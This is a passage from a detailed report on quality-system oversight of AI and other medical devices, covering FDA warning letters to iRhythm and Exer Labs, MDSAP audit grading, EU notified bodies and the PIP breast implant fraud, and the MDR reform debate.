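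The letter did not stop product reviews either. FDA was considering iRhythm's third-generation algorithm in April, and iRhythm (2026) announced its clearance with the second-quarter results. The next heart monitor, Zio MCT, has gone more slowly. iRhythm submitted it to FDA in September 2025 but now expects to file in 2027, according to Lincoln's (2026) summary of the company's third-quarter earnings call. Management said the latest delay was because it is giving priority to integrating a similar product from VitalConnect, which iRhythm bought in October.

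In March 2021, before FDA's investigators arrived, a US attorney's office in the Justice Department sent iRhythm a grand jury subpoena about its communications with FDA. The department's consumer protection branch sent another subpoena in April 2023. The company withheld some documents as privileged. A judge ordered it to hand over some of them in May 2025, and an appeals court suspended the order that July. In December 2025 the department also demanded information on the Zio AT and iRhythm's claims for reimbursement. These events come from the company's own February 2026 account of its legal proceedings, copied in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*. iRhythm wrote there that it was unclear what action, if any, the department would take once the privilege dispute ended.

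Shareholders also sued, alleging that iRhythm had misled them about the Zio AT's speed, accuracy and suitability for high-risk patients. The parties agreed to settle for $45 million, according to the *Notice of (I) Pendency of Class Action and Proposed Settlement* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. iRhythm and its chief executive, Quentin Blackford, deny wrongdoing. They argued that iRhythm had publicly disclosed the device's limits by November 2022 and that prescribing physicians understood them. The court gave preliminary approval in July 2026 and scheduled a final hearing for November 5. The settlement, about 5% of the revenue iRhythm expects for 2026, would go to investors rather than patients.

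### Exer Labs and the exercise equipment exemption

Exer Labs, a Denver company, sells Exer Scan, which uses AI to analyze how patients move. A chart in King & Spalding's *2025 Device Marketing Enforcement Letters* shows that the company had registered it as measuring exercise equipment. Devices of this type help with exercise rehabilitation and measure things such as a joint's range of motion. They do not normally need a 510(k), so no FDA reviewer had examined Exer Scan.

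The exemption no longer applies when a company sells such a device for a different purpose. Exer Labs advertised AI on its website to "Diagnose and Treat MSK [musculoskeletal] Disorders" and to screen patients with Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. In a February warning letter, *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025), FDA concluded that these uses were diagnostic functions that go beyond measuring exercise, and that the company needed clearance or approval.

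As with the X-ray program, the rules that apply depend on the purpose for which the company sells the software, so a company can sometimes fix the problem by changing its claims. FDA asked Exer Labs to stop distributing the product for the uses the agency had listed, but did not demand that the company withdraw it for measuring exercise.

Even an exempt device of this kind falls under the quality regulation, however, and the October 2024 inspection found that Exer Labs had not set up the basic parts of a quality system. It had no procedures for the following:

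- design controls
- complaints
- corrective and preventive action
- purchasing
- management review
- internal audits
- training

It had never held a management review or an internal audit. Global Key Solutions' *FDA Inspection 1252566* lists three further rules that investigators cited at the inspection, which concern procedures for reporting injuries to FDA, installation, and the appointment of a manager responsible for the quality system.

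After a customer complained that a software update had failed to install automatically, Exer Labs changed the design. It had no design control procedure to govern the change and no CAPA procedure requiring it to check whether other customers were running an outdated version. The change may well have been good, but a later investigator would have had no reliable way to find out.

Exer Labs replied to the investigator's findings on November 13, 2024, and said it planned to finish the missing procedures between January and March 2025. FDA judged three parts of the reply inadequate and could not yet assess the other four. The plan for internal audits repeatedly cited the wrong section of the regulation. FDA also wanted the company to review earlier quality problems and decide whether any needed a CAPA.

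If Exer Labs had filed a 510(k), a reviewer could have assessed its diagnostic claims, but the company treated its product as exempt. FDA staff could still have read the claims on the company's website without visiting Denver. Only an inspection was likely to reveal the missing procedures, which the company had never had. Treating the product as exempt probably also made an early inspection less likely.

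### What recurs in other warning letters

FDA sends warning letters mostly to companies that it already had reason to inspect and then found at fault. Developers that passed an inspection or never had one are missing from this group, so the letters reveal which faults FDA considers serious enough to write about, but not what share of AI developers have them.

Corrective and preventive action (CAPA) was the most cited quality problem in the 17 device warning letters that the law firm Covington reviewed for January to March in its *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026). Eleven of the letters alleged violations of the quality regulation. Nine of those cited CAPA, seven cited design controls and six cited complaint files. Covington's update for July to September 2025 found quality violations in 12 of 17 letters. These counts partly reflect where investigators looked, because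 CAPA was one of the four main parts of the old inspection method.

Several FDA warning letters to other companies with software products resemble the two cases, including two that cite faults also found at iRhythm. FDA warned Beta Bionics, whose software makes decisions about insulin doses, over its CAPA procedures and adverse event reporting, according to RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP, marketing authorization, and clinical trial violations*. In April 2025 it warned ICU Medical for changing an infusion pump's software without filing a new 510(k), BioWorld reported.

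Whoop, which sells wearable trackers, had a dispute more like that of Exer Labs, over whether its blood pressure feature was a wellness product or a medical device. FDA dropped its warning letter in June after Whoop changed the feature to meet the requirements for wellness products, according to *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature* (Reuter, 2026). A company can therefore resolve such a dispute without submitting evidence that its software works.

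Many letters sent in 2026 still cite the old regulation because the inspections took place before February 2. The first three letters under the new regulation went to Linemaster Switch, Koven Technologies and Nipro Renal Solutions, according to The FDA Group, a private consulting firm. All three cite clause 7.1 of ISO 13485, which requires companies to document how they manage risk as they plan and make a product. Risk management now accounts for more than 20% of all inspection citations, according to FDA Law Blog's *The QMSR is Here*.

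Two of the three inspections began on February 2 itself, so FDA allowed no grace period. iRhythm's faulty risk rating would be an obvious target under this clause. But none of the companies in those three inspections is mainly a software developer, and AI companies can learn little from their letters about how much risk analysis FDA will expect for a trained model.

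## One audit for five regulators

FDA's own investigators found the faults at iRhythm and Exer Labs, but outside auditors now make most of the routine visits. They work under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), in which one audit of a company's quality management system serves the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, which run the program. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* also lists seven affiliate members, including South Korea, Mexico and Israel, and four observers: the European Union, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the World Health Organization.

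### Who performs the audit and who pays

The regulators recognize auditing organizations, such as the certification companies BSI, TÜV SÜD and DEKRA, and the device company signs a contract with one of them, according to FDA's training material. The company also pays for the audits. Chen (2026), in the device-company guide *MDSAP in 2026*, estimates the fee at $25,000 to $55,000 for the first audit and $15,000 to $35,000 for each yearly audit after it, excluding travel. Fees rise with the number of sites, the number of staff and the risk of the device, so a small software developer with one office should pay near the bottom of those ranges.

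Audits follow a three-year cycle, which MDSAP (2024) sets out in its manual for auditors, the *Audit Approach*. The first audit has two stages. Auditors read the company's procedures to decide whether it is ready, then visit every site the certificate will name and examine the whole quality system. They return for a partial audit in each of the next two years and repeat the complete audit in the third.

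A partial audit always covers complaints, recalls and whatever has changed in the company and its products since the last visit. Auditors can choose what else to cover, but if the first partial audit covers design, the second normally covers production. The auditing organization can also add a short-notice audit after a serious complaint, and the regulators require unannounced audits when auditors have found high-grade failures.

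For the fictional X-ray company, this means that an outsider would ask about version 1.1 within about a year of its release.

### What the regulators do with the result

Canada has made the program a condition of sale for device classes II, III and IV, all but the lowest-risk class, according to Health Canada's *Requirements in the Recognition Process for MDSAP Auditing Organizations* (2018). Health Canada requires a valid certificate, in which the auditing organization attests that the company's system conforms to ISO 13485. The other regulators work from the audit report, according to MDSAP's policy on those reports. A company that drops out of the program loses its Canadian licenses, Chen writes.

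In the United States the program is voluntary. FDA accepts the report in place of a routine inspection but still sends its own investigators when it has a specific concern, is following up on earlier enforcement, or needs an inspection for a class III approval, according to BSI's *MDSAP*.

A developer that sells a 510(k) product only in the United States therefore has little reason to join. It would pay for a yearly audit to avoid an inspection that might not come for years. Many new AI companies are in this position, so the program probably reaches established exporters better than it reaches them.

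The incentive is stronger in Brazil, where the regulator can use an MDSAP report to issue the manufacturing certificate that higher-risk devices need. Chen estimates that this takes two to four months. Companies that rely on Brazilian inspectors instead may wait two years or more. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration usually does not audit companies that MDSAP auditors have visited, though it reserves the right to, according to its *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*.

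The five regulators share an audit, but they have no common rule on new versions. The table shows what each country may require when the X-ray company retrains its model.

| Country | Use of the audit | What a retrained version may require |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Part of the evidence for sale | Advance notice to the auditing organization of a substantial design change, for the highest-risk devices |
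| Brazil | Basis for the manufacturing certificate | New approval if the change is significant; "New software version" is one of the listed examples |
| Canada | Certificate compulsory for classes II to IV | Amended license for a significant change to a class III or IV device; a yearly statement covers other changes to the filed information |
| Japan | Evidence in reviews before sale and periodic checks afterwards | New application, change application or notification if the change directly affects safety or efficacy |
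| United States | Replaces routine inspections | New 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

The auditor checks that the company has made each of these decisions and submitted whatever was due. Like an FDA inspection, the audit usually happens when hospitals are already using the new version.

### From a complaint to the retrained model

Auditors begin with the company's management, then examine "measurement, analysis and improvement", which includes complaints and corrective action. Their findings there guide which design project they review, and that project guides what they examine in production. They look at suppliers along the way and return to management at the end. FDA's investigators rely on the risk file to choose what to examine, while MDSAP auditors rely more on records of past problems. If hospitals had complained about missed collapses on one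 make of X-ray machine, the auditors should pick version 1.1 to review.

Auditors check the design records to confirm that the software went through the company's design and risk management processes. For a change, they check that the company tested and approved it before release, looked for new risks, and considered the effect on devices already in use. The company must set acceptance criteria before testing. If the X-ray company chose "at least 90% of small collapses" as its criterion only after seeing a validation score of 92%, it would fail this requirement.

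MDSAP instructs auditors to limit their review of clinical evaluations to whether the company did one where necessary, whether it set criteria, and whether the results met them. Auditors do not assess whether a criterion such as 90% is good enough.

Supplier control requirements apply to anything a company receives from a supplier that affects the product, whether or not the company pays for it, so they should cover a pretrained model downloaded for free. The company needs a written agreement that the supplier will notify it of changes, which may be hard to get from someone who gives a model away. When the company first evaluates a supplier, it is not allowed to rely on the supplier's certificate alone. MDSAP auditors can also visit suppliers.

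The regulators revised the manual in February. They removed most citations of the old US regulation but kept specific checks on matters such as complaint handling and design, according to NSF's *MDSAP Audit Approach Update* (2026). They also added the first instructions on predetermined change control plans, in the task on notifying regulators of changes (MedDeviceGuide, *MDSAP Audit Preparation Guide*).

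### How auditors grade a failure

Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity, and grade each one from 1 to 5. The Global Harmonization Task Force, a group of regulators and device companies, developed the grading system because it wanted more detail than the usual "major" and "minor" (GHTF's *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012)). The program now applies an amended version (MDSAP's *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021)).

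The starting grade depends on which clause of ISO 13485 the company broke. Failures under clauses 4.1 to 6.3, which deal with matters such as documents, management and training, start at 1 because they affect the device only indirectly. Failures under clauses 6.4 to 8.5, which include design, purchasing and complaints, start at 3. There are two exceptions: the file describing the device starts at 3, and internal audits start at 1. The auditor then adds one point for each of these:

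- An audit in the previous three years found a failure under the same sub-clause.
- The company has no procedure for the activity and also failed to carry it out properly.
- The failure led the company to release a faulty device.

The total can reach 6, but auditors record a 6 as a 5 because GHTF reasoned that a 5 already represents enough risk to require intervention.

One of MDSAP's examples is a company that sells in Australia, Canada and the United States but whose procedure for reporting injuries omits Australia. After an injury in Canada, the company notifies the Canadian and US regulators without considering whether to notify the Australian one. The auditor should cite the clause on reporting to regulators, not the one on documents, so the failure starts at grade 3. The rule on missing procedures raises it to 4, because the procedure omits one country entirely and the company then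 failed to meet that country's requirement. If an earlier audit in the three-year window had cited the same sub-clause, the grade would be 5.

According to Chen, an auditing organization that gives a grade of 5 must notify all the regulators within five days. A failure can reach 5 only if it starts at 3 and gains at least two points, because one that starts at 1 can rise no higher than 4. Exer Labs had no procedure for internal audits and had never conducted one, a failure that would have received a 2 on a first MDSAP audit.

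### Grading a retrained model with no validation record

Suppose the X-ray company retrains its model again and releases version 1.2, and the auditor finds no record that anyone validated it. The company might argue that it only lost a document, which would be a record-keeping failure with a starting grade of 1. But MDSAP instructs auditors to choose the requirement that gives the highest grade when several apply, and to cite a clause with direct impact if the failure could affect safety. The auditor would therefore cite the clause on design changes, which has a starting grade of 3. The final grade would depend on the circumstances.

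| | Record missing, nothing else wrong | Procedure also omits retraining | Version 1.2 also fails its specificity requirement | Earlier audit also cited the sub-clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting grade | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No procedure | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty device released | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Recorded grade | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The auditor could not add the point for a missing procedure if the company's procedure mentioned retraining but gave no useful detail. Under the 2012 rules, the lack of a procedure was enough by itself to add the point.

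The point for a faulty device is the hardest to judge, because a missing record does not prove that the model is bad. If the company now tests version 1.2 and finds a specificity of 93% against a requirement of 95%, the point clearly applies. If it never runs the test, the auditor has much less evidence. A company that tests late and reports a bad result can therefore get a higher grade than one that never tests.

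The sum does not reflect how many patients the failure could hurt or how badly. Five unvalidated versions would normally count as one failure with five examples, and later corrections do not lower the grade. MDSAP deliberately gives the audit no overall score, leaving each regulator to decide what the individual grades mean.

### Arguments over the program

The main argument for the program is that it saves effort. A company that sells in all five countries can host one routine audit instead of several, and regulators can spend their inspectors' time elsewhere. Common grading also helps regulators trust each other's information. In *Workshop*, an FDA presentation on the grading system, Winter (2018) listed the system's aims, including consistency, transparency, mutual acceptance of results, and each regulator's freedom to make its own decisions.

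The evaluation of the program is limited. The regulators ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016 and measured it against criteria they had set in advance. In 2017 their governing council concluded that the program was viable. The council was judging its own project, and viability means that the arrangement works for regulators and auditors, not that audited companies make safer devices.

The most obvious objection is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. Economists have studied this conflict of interest in field experiments on other kinds of audit. Auditing organizations know about the problem. *The Evolution of MDSAP* (Quendler and Parkinson, 2019), a BSI presentation, lists "Regulators are the customer" first under the mindset expected of auditors. The regulators also assess the auditing organizations, and MDSAP's instructions for those assessments include an annex on threats to impartiality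 from consulting work. As a further check, regulators can audit device companies themselves.

Read literally, however, the grading rules add a point for a repeated failure only if the same auditing organization made the earlier finding. A company could then avoid the point by hiring a different organization.

Under MDSAP's *Guidelines on the Nonconformity Grading and Exchange Form* (2021), auditors issue the graded form to the company and share it with the regulators. Neither the form nor the audit report is public, and the certificate carries no grades, so such problems are hard to see from outside. FDA's warning letter to iRhythm, by contrast, is public. If an MDSAP auditor had found the same limit on alerts, iRhythm and the regulators would have known, but physicians would still have had to wait for a recall or a public warning to learn of it.

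This secrecy keeps competitors from seeing the designs described in the reports, and companies may answer questions more openly if their answers won't be published. But it also prevents independent researchers from checking whether companies with high grades go on to have more recalls, which would be the simplest test of whether the grades mean anything.

Auditors may also lack the expertise to assess AI. The software task in the 2024 manual is little more than a page long, while sterilization has its own annex. The task covers unit tests, system tests and trials at users' sites, but not training data or declining performance after release. An audit team can bring in a specialist, and the new instructions on change control plans at least direct auditors' attention to AI devices. Chen writes that auditors following them verify that a company followed its documented steps for testing and risk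 management when it updated a model within an authorized plan. An auditor without machine learning experience can do that and still miss that the company had tuned the model on its test set, because the validation record would be complete and the scores would look excellent.

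## European quality system certificates and the PIP implant fraud

Several of the auditing companies in MDSAP, including BSI, TÜV SÜD and DEKRA, are also notified bodies in the European Union. In MDSAP, they audit the company and leave the device to regulators. As notified bodies, they also review the technical files of some or all of the company's devices and issue the certificates that most medical software needs before it can carry the CE mark and go on sale. No EU agency clears devices the way FDA does. National authorities designate the notified bodies and police the market, and each developer chooses and pays its own notified body.

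The European Union regulates medical devices under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). It replaced older directives, one of which governed the breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP had a certified quality system but filled most of its implants with unapproved silicone.

### Which software needs a notified body

EU law sorts devices by rising risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 of the classification annex puts software in class IIa if its output informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery, and to III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. Most AI software therefore falls in class IIa, and much of the rest in IIb. Under the old directive, most stand-alone software was in class I, so its developers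 declared their own conformity and no outsider checked the program or the company.

The fictional X-ray program is a borderline case. It only changes the order in which a radiologist reads images, which supports class IIa. But a collapsed lung can kill, so a very literal reading of Rule 11 would put the program in class III. A notified body would probably choose IIa or IIb, and the procedure is nearly the same for both.

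### What the quality system must contain

Article 10(9) requires a quality management system from every developer, in proportion to the risk class and type of device. The system must cover at least:

- a strategy for complying with the regulation, including procedures for managing changes to devices
- the safety and performance requirements that apply, and the options for meeting them
- management's responsibilities
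- resources, including the choice and control of suppliers
- risk management
- clinical evaluation, including follow-up after sale
- planning, design, development, production and service
- device identifiers
- surveillance of devices on the market
- communication with authorities, notified bodies and customers
- reports of serious incidents and of corrections in the field
- corrective and preventive action, with a check that it worked
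- measurement, data analysis and product improvement

Most of the European quality system requirements overlap with ISO 13485. The main addition is clinical evaluation, the developer's ongoing assessment of the clinical data on its device. In the United States, clinical evidence for the X-ray program matters mainly when the company files a submission. In Europe, the company needs a standing procedure for collecting and updating that evidence, and an auditor can ask to see it in use.

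The regulation also requires each developer to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance, with either a relevant degree and one year's experience or four years' experience. Small companies may use an outsider. This person must make sure that each device is checked against the quality system before release, and the company may not penalize them for doing the job properly.

### Annex IX, from application to renewal

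Software developers usually follow Annex IX, which combines an audit of the company with a review of its files. The X-ray company applies to one notified body. It must declare that it has not applied to another for the same quality system, or disclose any earlier application, so that it cannot hide a refusal. It gives the notified body its quality manual and procedures, its plans for surveillance and clinical evaluation, and access to the technical documentation.

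The notified body then audits the company on its premises and, if appropriate, visits its suppliers. At least one member of the audit team must have assessed the technology before, or the notified body must justify the team's composition in writing. If the company follows a harmonized standard, one the EU has formally recognized, auditors presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

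The technical files come next, and here the risk class matters most.

| | Class IIa | Class IIb | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read before certification | At least one device per category | At least one per generic device group; every device for most implants | Every device |
| Certificates | One for the quality system | One for the quality system; a second for most implants | One for the quality system and one for each device's documentation |
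| Files read in later years | Further samples | Further samples | Changes to the approved device |
| Tests of essential parts and materials | Not required | Not required | Required during surveillance |

Sampling may leave most of a large product range unreviewed for years, but the X-ray program is its developer's only product, so its file would be reviewed in full even in class IIa. The reviewers look at the clinical evidence, the balance of benefit and risk, the instructions for use and the plan for post-market surveillance. This resembles an FDA product review more than an MDSAP audit does.

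A certificate lasts at most five years, and renewing it requires a reassessment. While the certificate is valid, the notified body must audit the company at least once every 12 months, including on site. It must also carry out an unannounced audit at a random time at least once every five years, following a plan it does not share with the company. For these audits it tests a sample of devices from production, or it can take samples from the market. If a sample differs from the technical file, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate. A lead auditor should not normally visit the same company for more than three years running.

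### The type-examination route

Under Annex X, the notified body examines a specimen that represents the planned production, called a "type", and its documentation, then certifies the design. Under Annex XI, the developer shows that its products match the type, either through a certified production quality system or by having the notified body verify the products. Developers of class III and IIb devices can use these two annexes instead of Annex IX. Developers of class IIa devices can skip the type examination and combine Annex XI with their own technical documentation.

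The type-examination route suits a factory that makes one stable design in large numbers, where the main risk is variation between units. Copies of a software version are identical, so checking them against the approved type is of little use. Each retrained model, however, departs from the type and may need a new approval. Annex IX examines the company's design procedures, where software faults usually originate.

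### What to tell the notified body about a change

A developer must inform its notified body of any planned substantial change to the quality system or to the range of devices it covers. The notified body assesses the plan, decides whether another audit is needed, and records its approval in a supplement to the certificate. The regulation does not define "substantial". Moving the X-ray company's image labeling from staff radiologists to a contractor would probably count, as would a new procedure for deciding which retrained models need clinical testing, but a new template for meeting minutes would not.

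In the EU, the developer of a class III device needs approval before making any change that "could affect the safety and performance of the device" or its conditions of use. The American test for a new 510(k) covers changes that could *significantly* affect safety or effectiveness, but the EU wording has no such qualifier. A class III developer would therefore find it hard to argue that a retrained model doesn't need approval.

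That clause does not apply to class IIa software, because the certificate covers the company's quality system rather than the individual design. Notified bodies must instead use their contracts to require manufacturers to report changes to the approved design, the intended use and the claims made for the device. The X-ray company would have to read its contract to learn exactly what to report about version 1.1.

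Two other texts help to decide which changes to report. The annex on device identifiers requires a new identifier when a change to software affects its original performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data, and gives modified algorithms as an example. Bug fixes and security patches need only a new production number. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, covers "significant" changes to older devices still on sale under the directives. It generally treats a changed algorithm as significant, but not a security update or a corrected error. Version 1.1 keeps the old code but has new weights, a lower threshold and different results, so a cautious company would report it.

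If the company reports the change, an outsider can object before hospitals get the new model, which the American 510(k) system does not guarantee. If the company decides the change is too small to report, the next check is the yearly audit. FDA investigators arrived nearly three years after iRhythm changed its algorithm without reporting it.

Under the guidance on older devices, software that already had a certificate under the directives, or that was in class I and now needs one, may stay on sale until the end of 2028 if its developer meets conditions that include applying for a new certificate in time and making no significant change to the design or intended purpose. (The deadline for class III devices and most class IIb implants is the end of 2027.) As a side effect, a company whose old model misses small collapses has a legal reason to leave it unchanged.

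### The silicone at Poly Implant Prothèse

Jean-Claude Mas founded PIP near Toulon, France, in 1991. The technical file for its silicone implants described a medical-grade gel from NuSil, an American supplier, but PIP filled most of the implants with a much cheaper gel that it mixed itself from industrial silicone.

The German company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body. Its task covered the quality system, the design of the implants and surveillance after sale. Its auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and PIP knew about every visit in advance. In that time they never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Mas later admitted to police that staff hid the unapproved material and the related documents before auditors came.

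PIP thus passed both kinds of assessment. TÜV Rheinland examined the design of an implant containing NuSil gel and audited a factory that had procedures for making that implant. Both assessments relied on what PIP chose to show, and neither included opening an implant to check its contents.

In May 2000 an FDA investigator inspected the same factory, because PIP wanted to sell saline-filled implants in the United States, and found numerous breaches of the quality rules. FDA sent PIP a warning letter that June. The letter concerned a different product, and the investigator did not find the industrial silicone, but the breaches were reason to watch the company more closely. TÜV Rheinland continued to certify PIP for another decade.

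The fraud came to light after surgeons reported a rising number of ruptured implants to the French device regulator, then called Afssaps. Its inspectors went to the factory in March 2010, found containers of the unapproved material, and stopped sales within weeks. PIP collapsed the same year. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women in about 65 countries had its implants, about 30,000 of them in France. A British expert group concluded in 2012 that the implants were roughly two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of a long-term toxic effect. In 2013 a court in Marseille sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

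### Suing the auditor

PIP had no money left, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, including Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the French findings. She argued that TÜV Rheinland could have detected the fraud by reviewing PIP's business records, testing products and carrying out unannounced audits, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the 1993 directive required.

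The court answered in February 2017 that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. It did have to act once it had evidence that a device might not comply, as Irish Legal News reported in *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. The court also helped the patients by holding that notified bodies are there to protect the end users of devices. But it left each country's courts to decide whether a negligent notified body owes those users damages. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, thought the judges had simply returned the problem to the national courts.

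The outcome was not surprising, because the text the court was interpreting allowed unannounced visits but did not require them. However, a notified body must investigate when it has evidence of a fault, yet it may skip the checks most likely to produce that evidence, so a careful fraudster could keep the duty to investigate from ever arising.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, the commercial court in Toulon ruled in 2013 that TÜV Rheinland was liable whether or not PIP had deceived it. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015. France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and held it liable to women who received their implants from September 2006 onward.

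A patient's chance of compensation from the auditor has therefore depended on where she sued and when she had the operation. The same uncertainty affects other products, since the EU relies on notified bodies for many products besides medical devices. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* examines what *Schmitt* implies for private certification across EU law.

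### Did the 2017 regulation fix it?

The EU adopted the new regulation less than two months after the *Schmitt* judgment. Its defenders can point to rules that address nearly every problem exposed by the PIP case.

| Weakness at PIP | Rule in the 2017 regulation | What is still weak |
|---|---|---|
| PIP knew about every audit in advance | An unannounced audit at least every five years | The guaranteed minimum over PIP's last twelve years would have been two visits |
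| Nobody tested the implants | Tests of samples at unannounced audits | The tests follow the same five-year minimum |
| Nobody compared gel purchases with output | For class III, tests of essential materials and, "where appropriate", a check of quantities | The notified body decides when it is appropriate; classes IIa and IIb are outside the rule |
| One auditor could keep a client indefinitely | Lead auditors normally rotate after three years | The company still chooses and pays the notified body |
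| PIP could not pay its victims | Developers need financial cover in proportion to risk and company size | National law still decides whether the notified body owes anything |

Of these checks, comparing PIP's purchases from NuSil with the number of implants it sold looks like the best. PIP could hide barrels from a visitor, but it could not easily falsify its purchase figures, because NuSil kept its own books. A yearly comparison would probably have exposed the fraud within a year or two of its start. Unannounced visits are less certain to work, because auditors must also look in the right place on the right day.

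Notified bodies interpreted their duties differently, so after the scandal the European Commission (2013) issued a recommendation on audits. It asked them to make unannounced visits at least once every three years. The regulation later made these visits legally binding but lowered the minimum to once every five years.

Employees at PIP knew about the gel, and some moved the barrels. The regulation protects the person responsible for regulatory compliance from retaliation, but at a company like PIP that person might well have been part of the fraud.

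National authorities and the Commission also supervise notified bodies much more closely than they did in 2010, assessing them jointly before designation and reassessing them regularly afterwards. This is an improvement, but it checks whether a notified body follows its procedures, and TÜV Rheinland had largely done what the directive required, at least in the German courts' view.

### What a dishonest software developer could do

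Auditors of software also depend heavily on records that the company selects. A developer could show them the validation report for one model and send hospitals a different model. It could evaluate a model on the same test set twenty times, tune it after each run, and report only the last result. It could claim that three radiologists had labeled images when one student had done so. In each case the records would describe a sound product, as PIP's did.

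A software company's motive for fraud would differ from PIP's. PIP saved money on every implant by using industrial silicone, whereas copying a program costs almost nothing, whatever it contains. A software company saves money by cheating during development, on data, labels and clinical tests, which auditors see mostly as documents in their yearly audits.

But software also leaves records that silicone does not. Version control systems date each change, cloud providers bill for each training run, and hospital servers may log which version handled which image. If the release record for version 1.1 contains a digital fingerprint of the weights, an auditor can check it against the file on a hospital's server in a few minutes. A match is good evidence for every hospital running that file, whereas testing the gel destroyed the implant and did not show what other implants contained.

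Logs kept by the company are less reliable, because the company can edit them or choose which ones to show. If the model runs on the developer's cloud servers, the hospital may have no independent copy to check. The software equivalent of NuSil's invoices is evidence that someone else holds, such as the contract with the hospital that supplied 9,000 new X-rays, the labeling firm's timesheets or the cloud provider's bills. The regulation's check on quantities would be a good model for comparing the company's records with this evidence, but it covers only class III devices and was designed for materials. A notified body can ask for these records at a surveillance audit of class IIa software, but it is not clearly required to.

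Honest mistakes are probably more common than fraud. iRhythm filed complaints where nobody reviewed them, but it did not hide them from FDA. An ordinary announced audit can find that kind of mistake if the auditor follows complaints back to the design, as MDSAP's instructions require.

### The queue for certificates

The stricter rules made certification slower. Europe had roughly 80 notified bodies for medical devices at the time of the PIP scandal, and about 50 were designated under the new regulation in 2025. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued only 1,990 certificates, while more than 20,000 certificates under the old directives were nearing expiry. In industry surveys that year, the usual wait was 13 to 18 months. The EU responded in 2023 by extending the transition deadlines to 2027 and 2028.

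Complaints have continued. In *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, an article for the Scottish innovation agency InnoScot Health, Gemmell (2026) blames a shortage of notified bodies for the backlog and lists unpredictable delays, high compliance costs and interpretations that differ between countries. Notified bodies must publish their standard fees, usually including hourly rates for auditors and file reviewers. A developer can therefore compare prices but can't know the total until it knows how many hours its file will take. A small software company pays for the first audit and file review, annual surveillance audits, the review of any reported change, and reassessment within five years.

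These costs affect safety as well as profits. If reporting version 1.1 means months of waiting and another bill, the company has an incentive to call the change minor, or to bundle several improvements into one yearly release and leave hospitals with the worse model until then.

### The proposed revision

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the regulation and its sister law on laboratory tests. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Legislative proposal* (2025), the main aim is to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend the AI Act, which adds its own quality requirements for AI medical software.

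The proposal would end fixed five-year recertification and loosen the classification rules for some devices, as Trevino explained in September in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. It also sets time limits for notified bodies. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, supports open-ended certificates and simpler change control, and believes they would preserve a high level of patient safety.

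The notified bodies object most strongly to the proposed cuts to unannounced audits. According to *Medizinprodukte*, a press release from TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, they warned in an open letter in July that the proposal would largely abolish these audits. The association's managing director, Joachim Bühler, argued that in many cases inspectors would find defects only after a suspicion had arisen or someone had been hurt. The PIP case fits this description closely. TÜV-Verband is an interested party, however. TÜV Rheinland is a member, and the association complains in the same press release that the reform endangers the notified bodies' finances.

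PIP prepared for all eight of its announced audits, so the case gives little reason to think that more announced audits would catch a fraud, and good reason to keep unannounced ones. The Commission's case is stronger on recertification. Reassessment every five years repeats much of what yearly surveillance covers and takes up reviewers whom other developers are waiting for.

On December 3, 2026, Parliament's public health committee approved a version of the MDR and IVDR revisions that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband called it a missed chance to improve patient safety. On December 8, EU health ministers reached a political agreement on the Council's version, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). Parliament and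 the Council must still agree on a single text, and until then the existing rules on yearly and unannounced audits apply.

Notified bodies need information about risk to adjust their oversight to it. RAPS reported that in August a trade group asked the authorities to give them access to Eudamed, the EU's medical device database, so that they could do the work the reform envisages. Access may not be enough for AI software, because harm from it is less likely to be reported. Women with ruptured implants went back to their surgeons, who reported the ruptures. Hospitals are much less likely to report a collapsed lung that the X-ray program failed to flag, and without such reports the database will contain nothing to prompt an audit.

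## Quality system duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, gives most developers of AI medical devices a second set of quality system duties. The law has been in force since August 2024, but these duties do not start until August 2, 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by one year this July. The notified bodies that audit device companies under the MDR will also check compliance with the new duties, unless a pending reform of the MDR removes those duties first.

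### Which devices are high-risk

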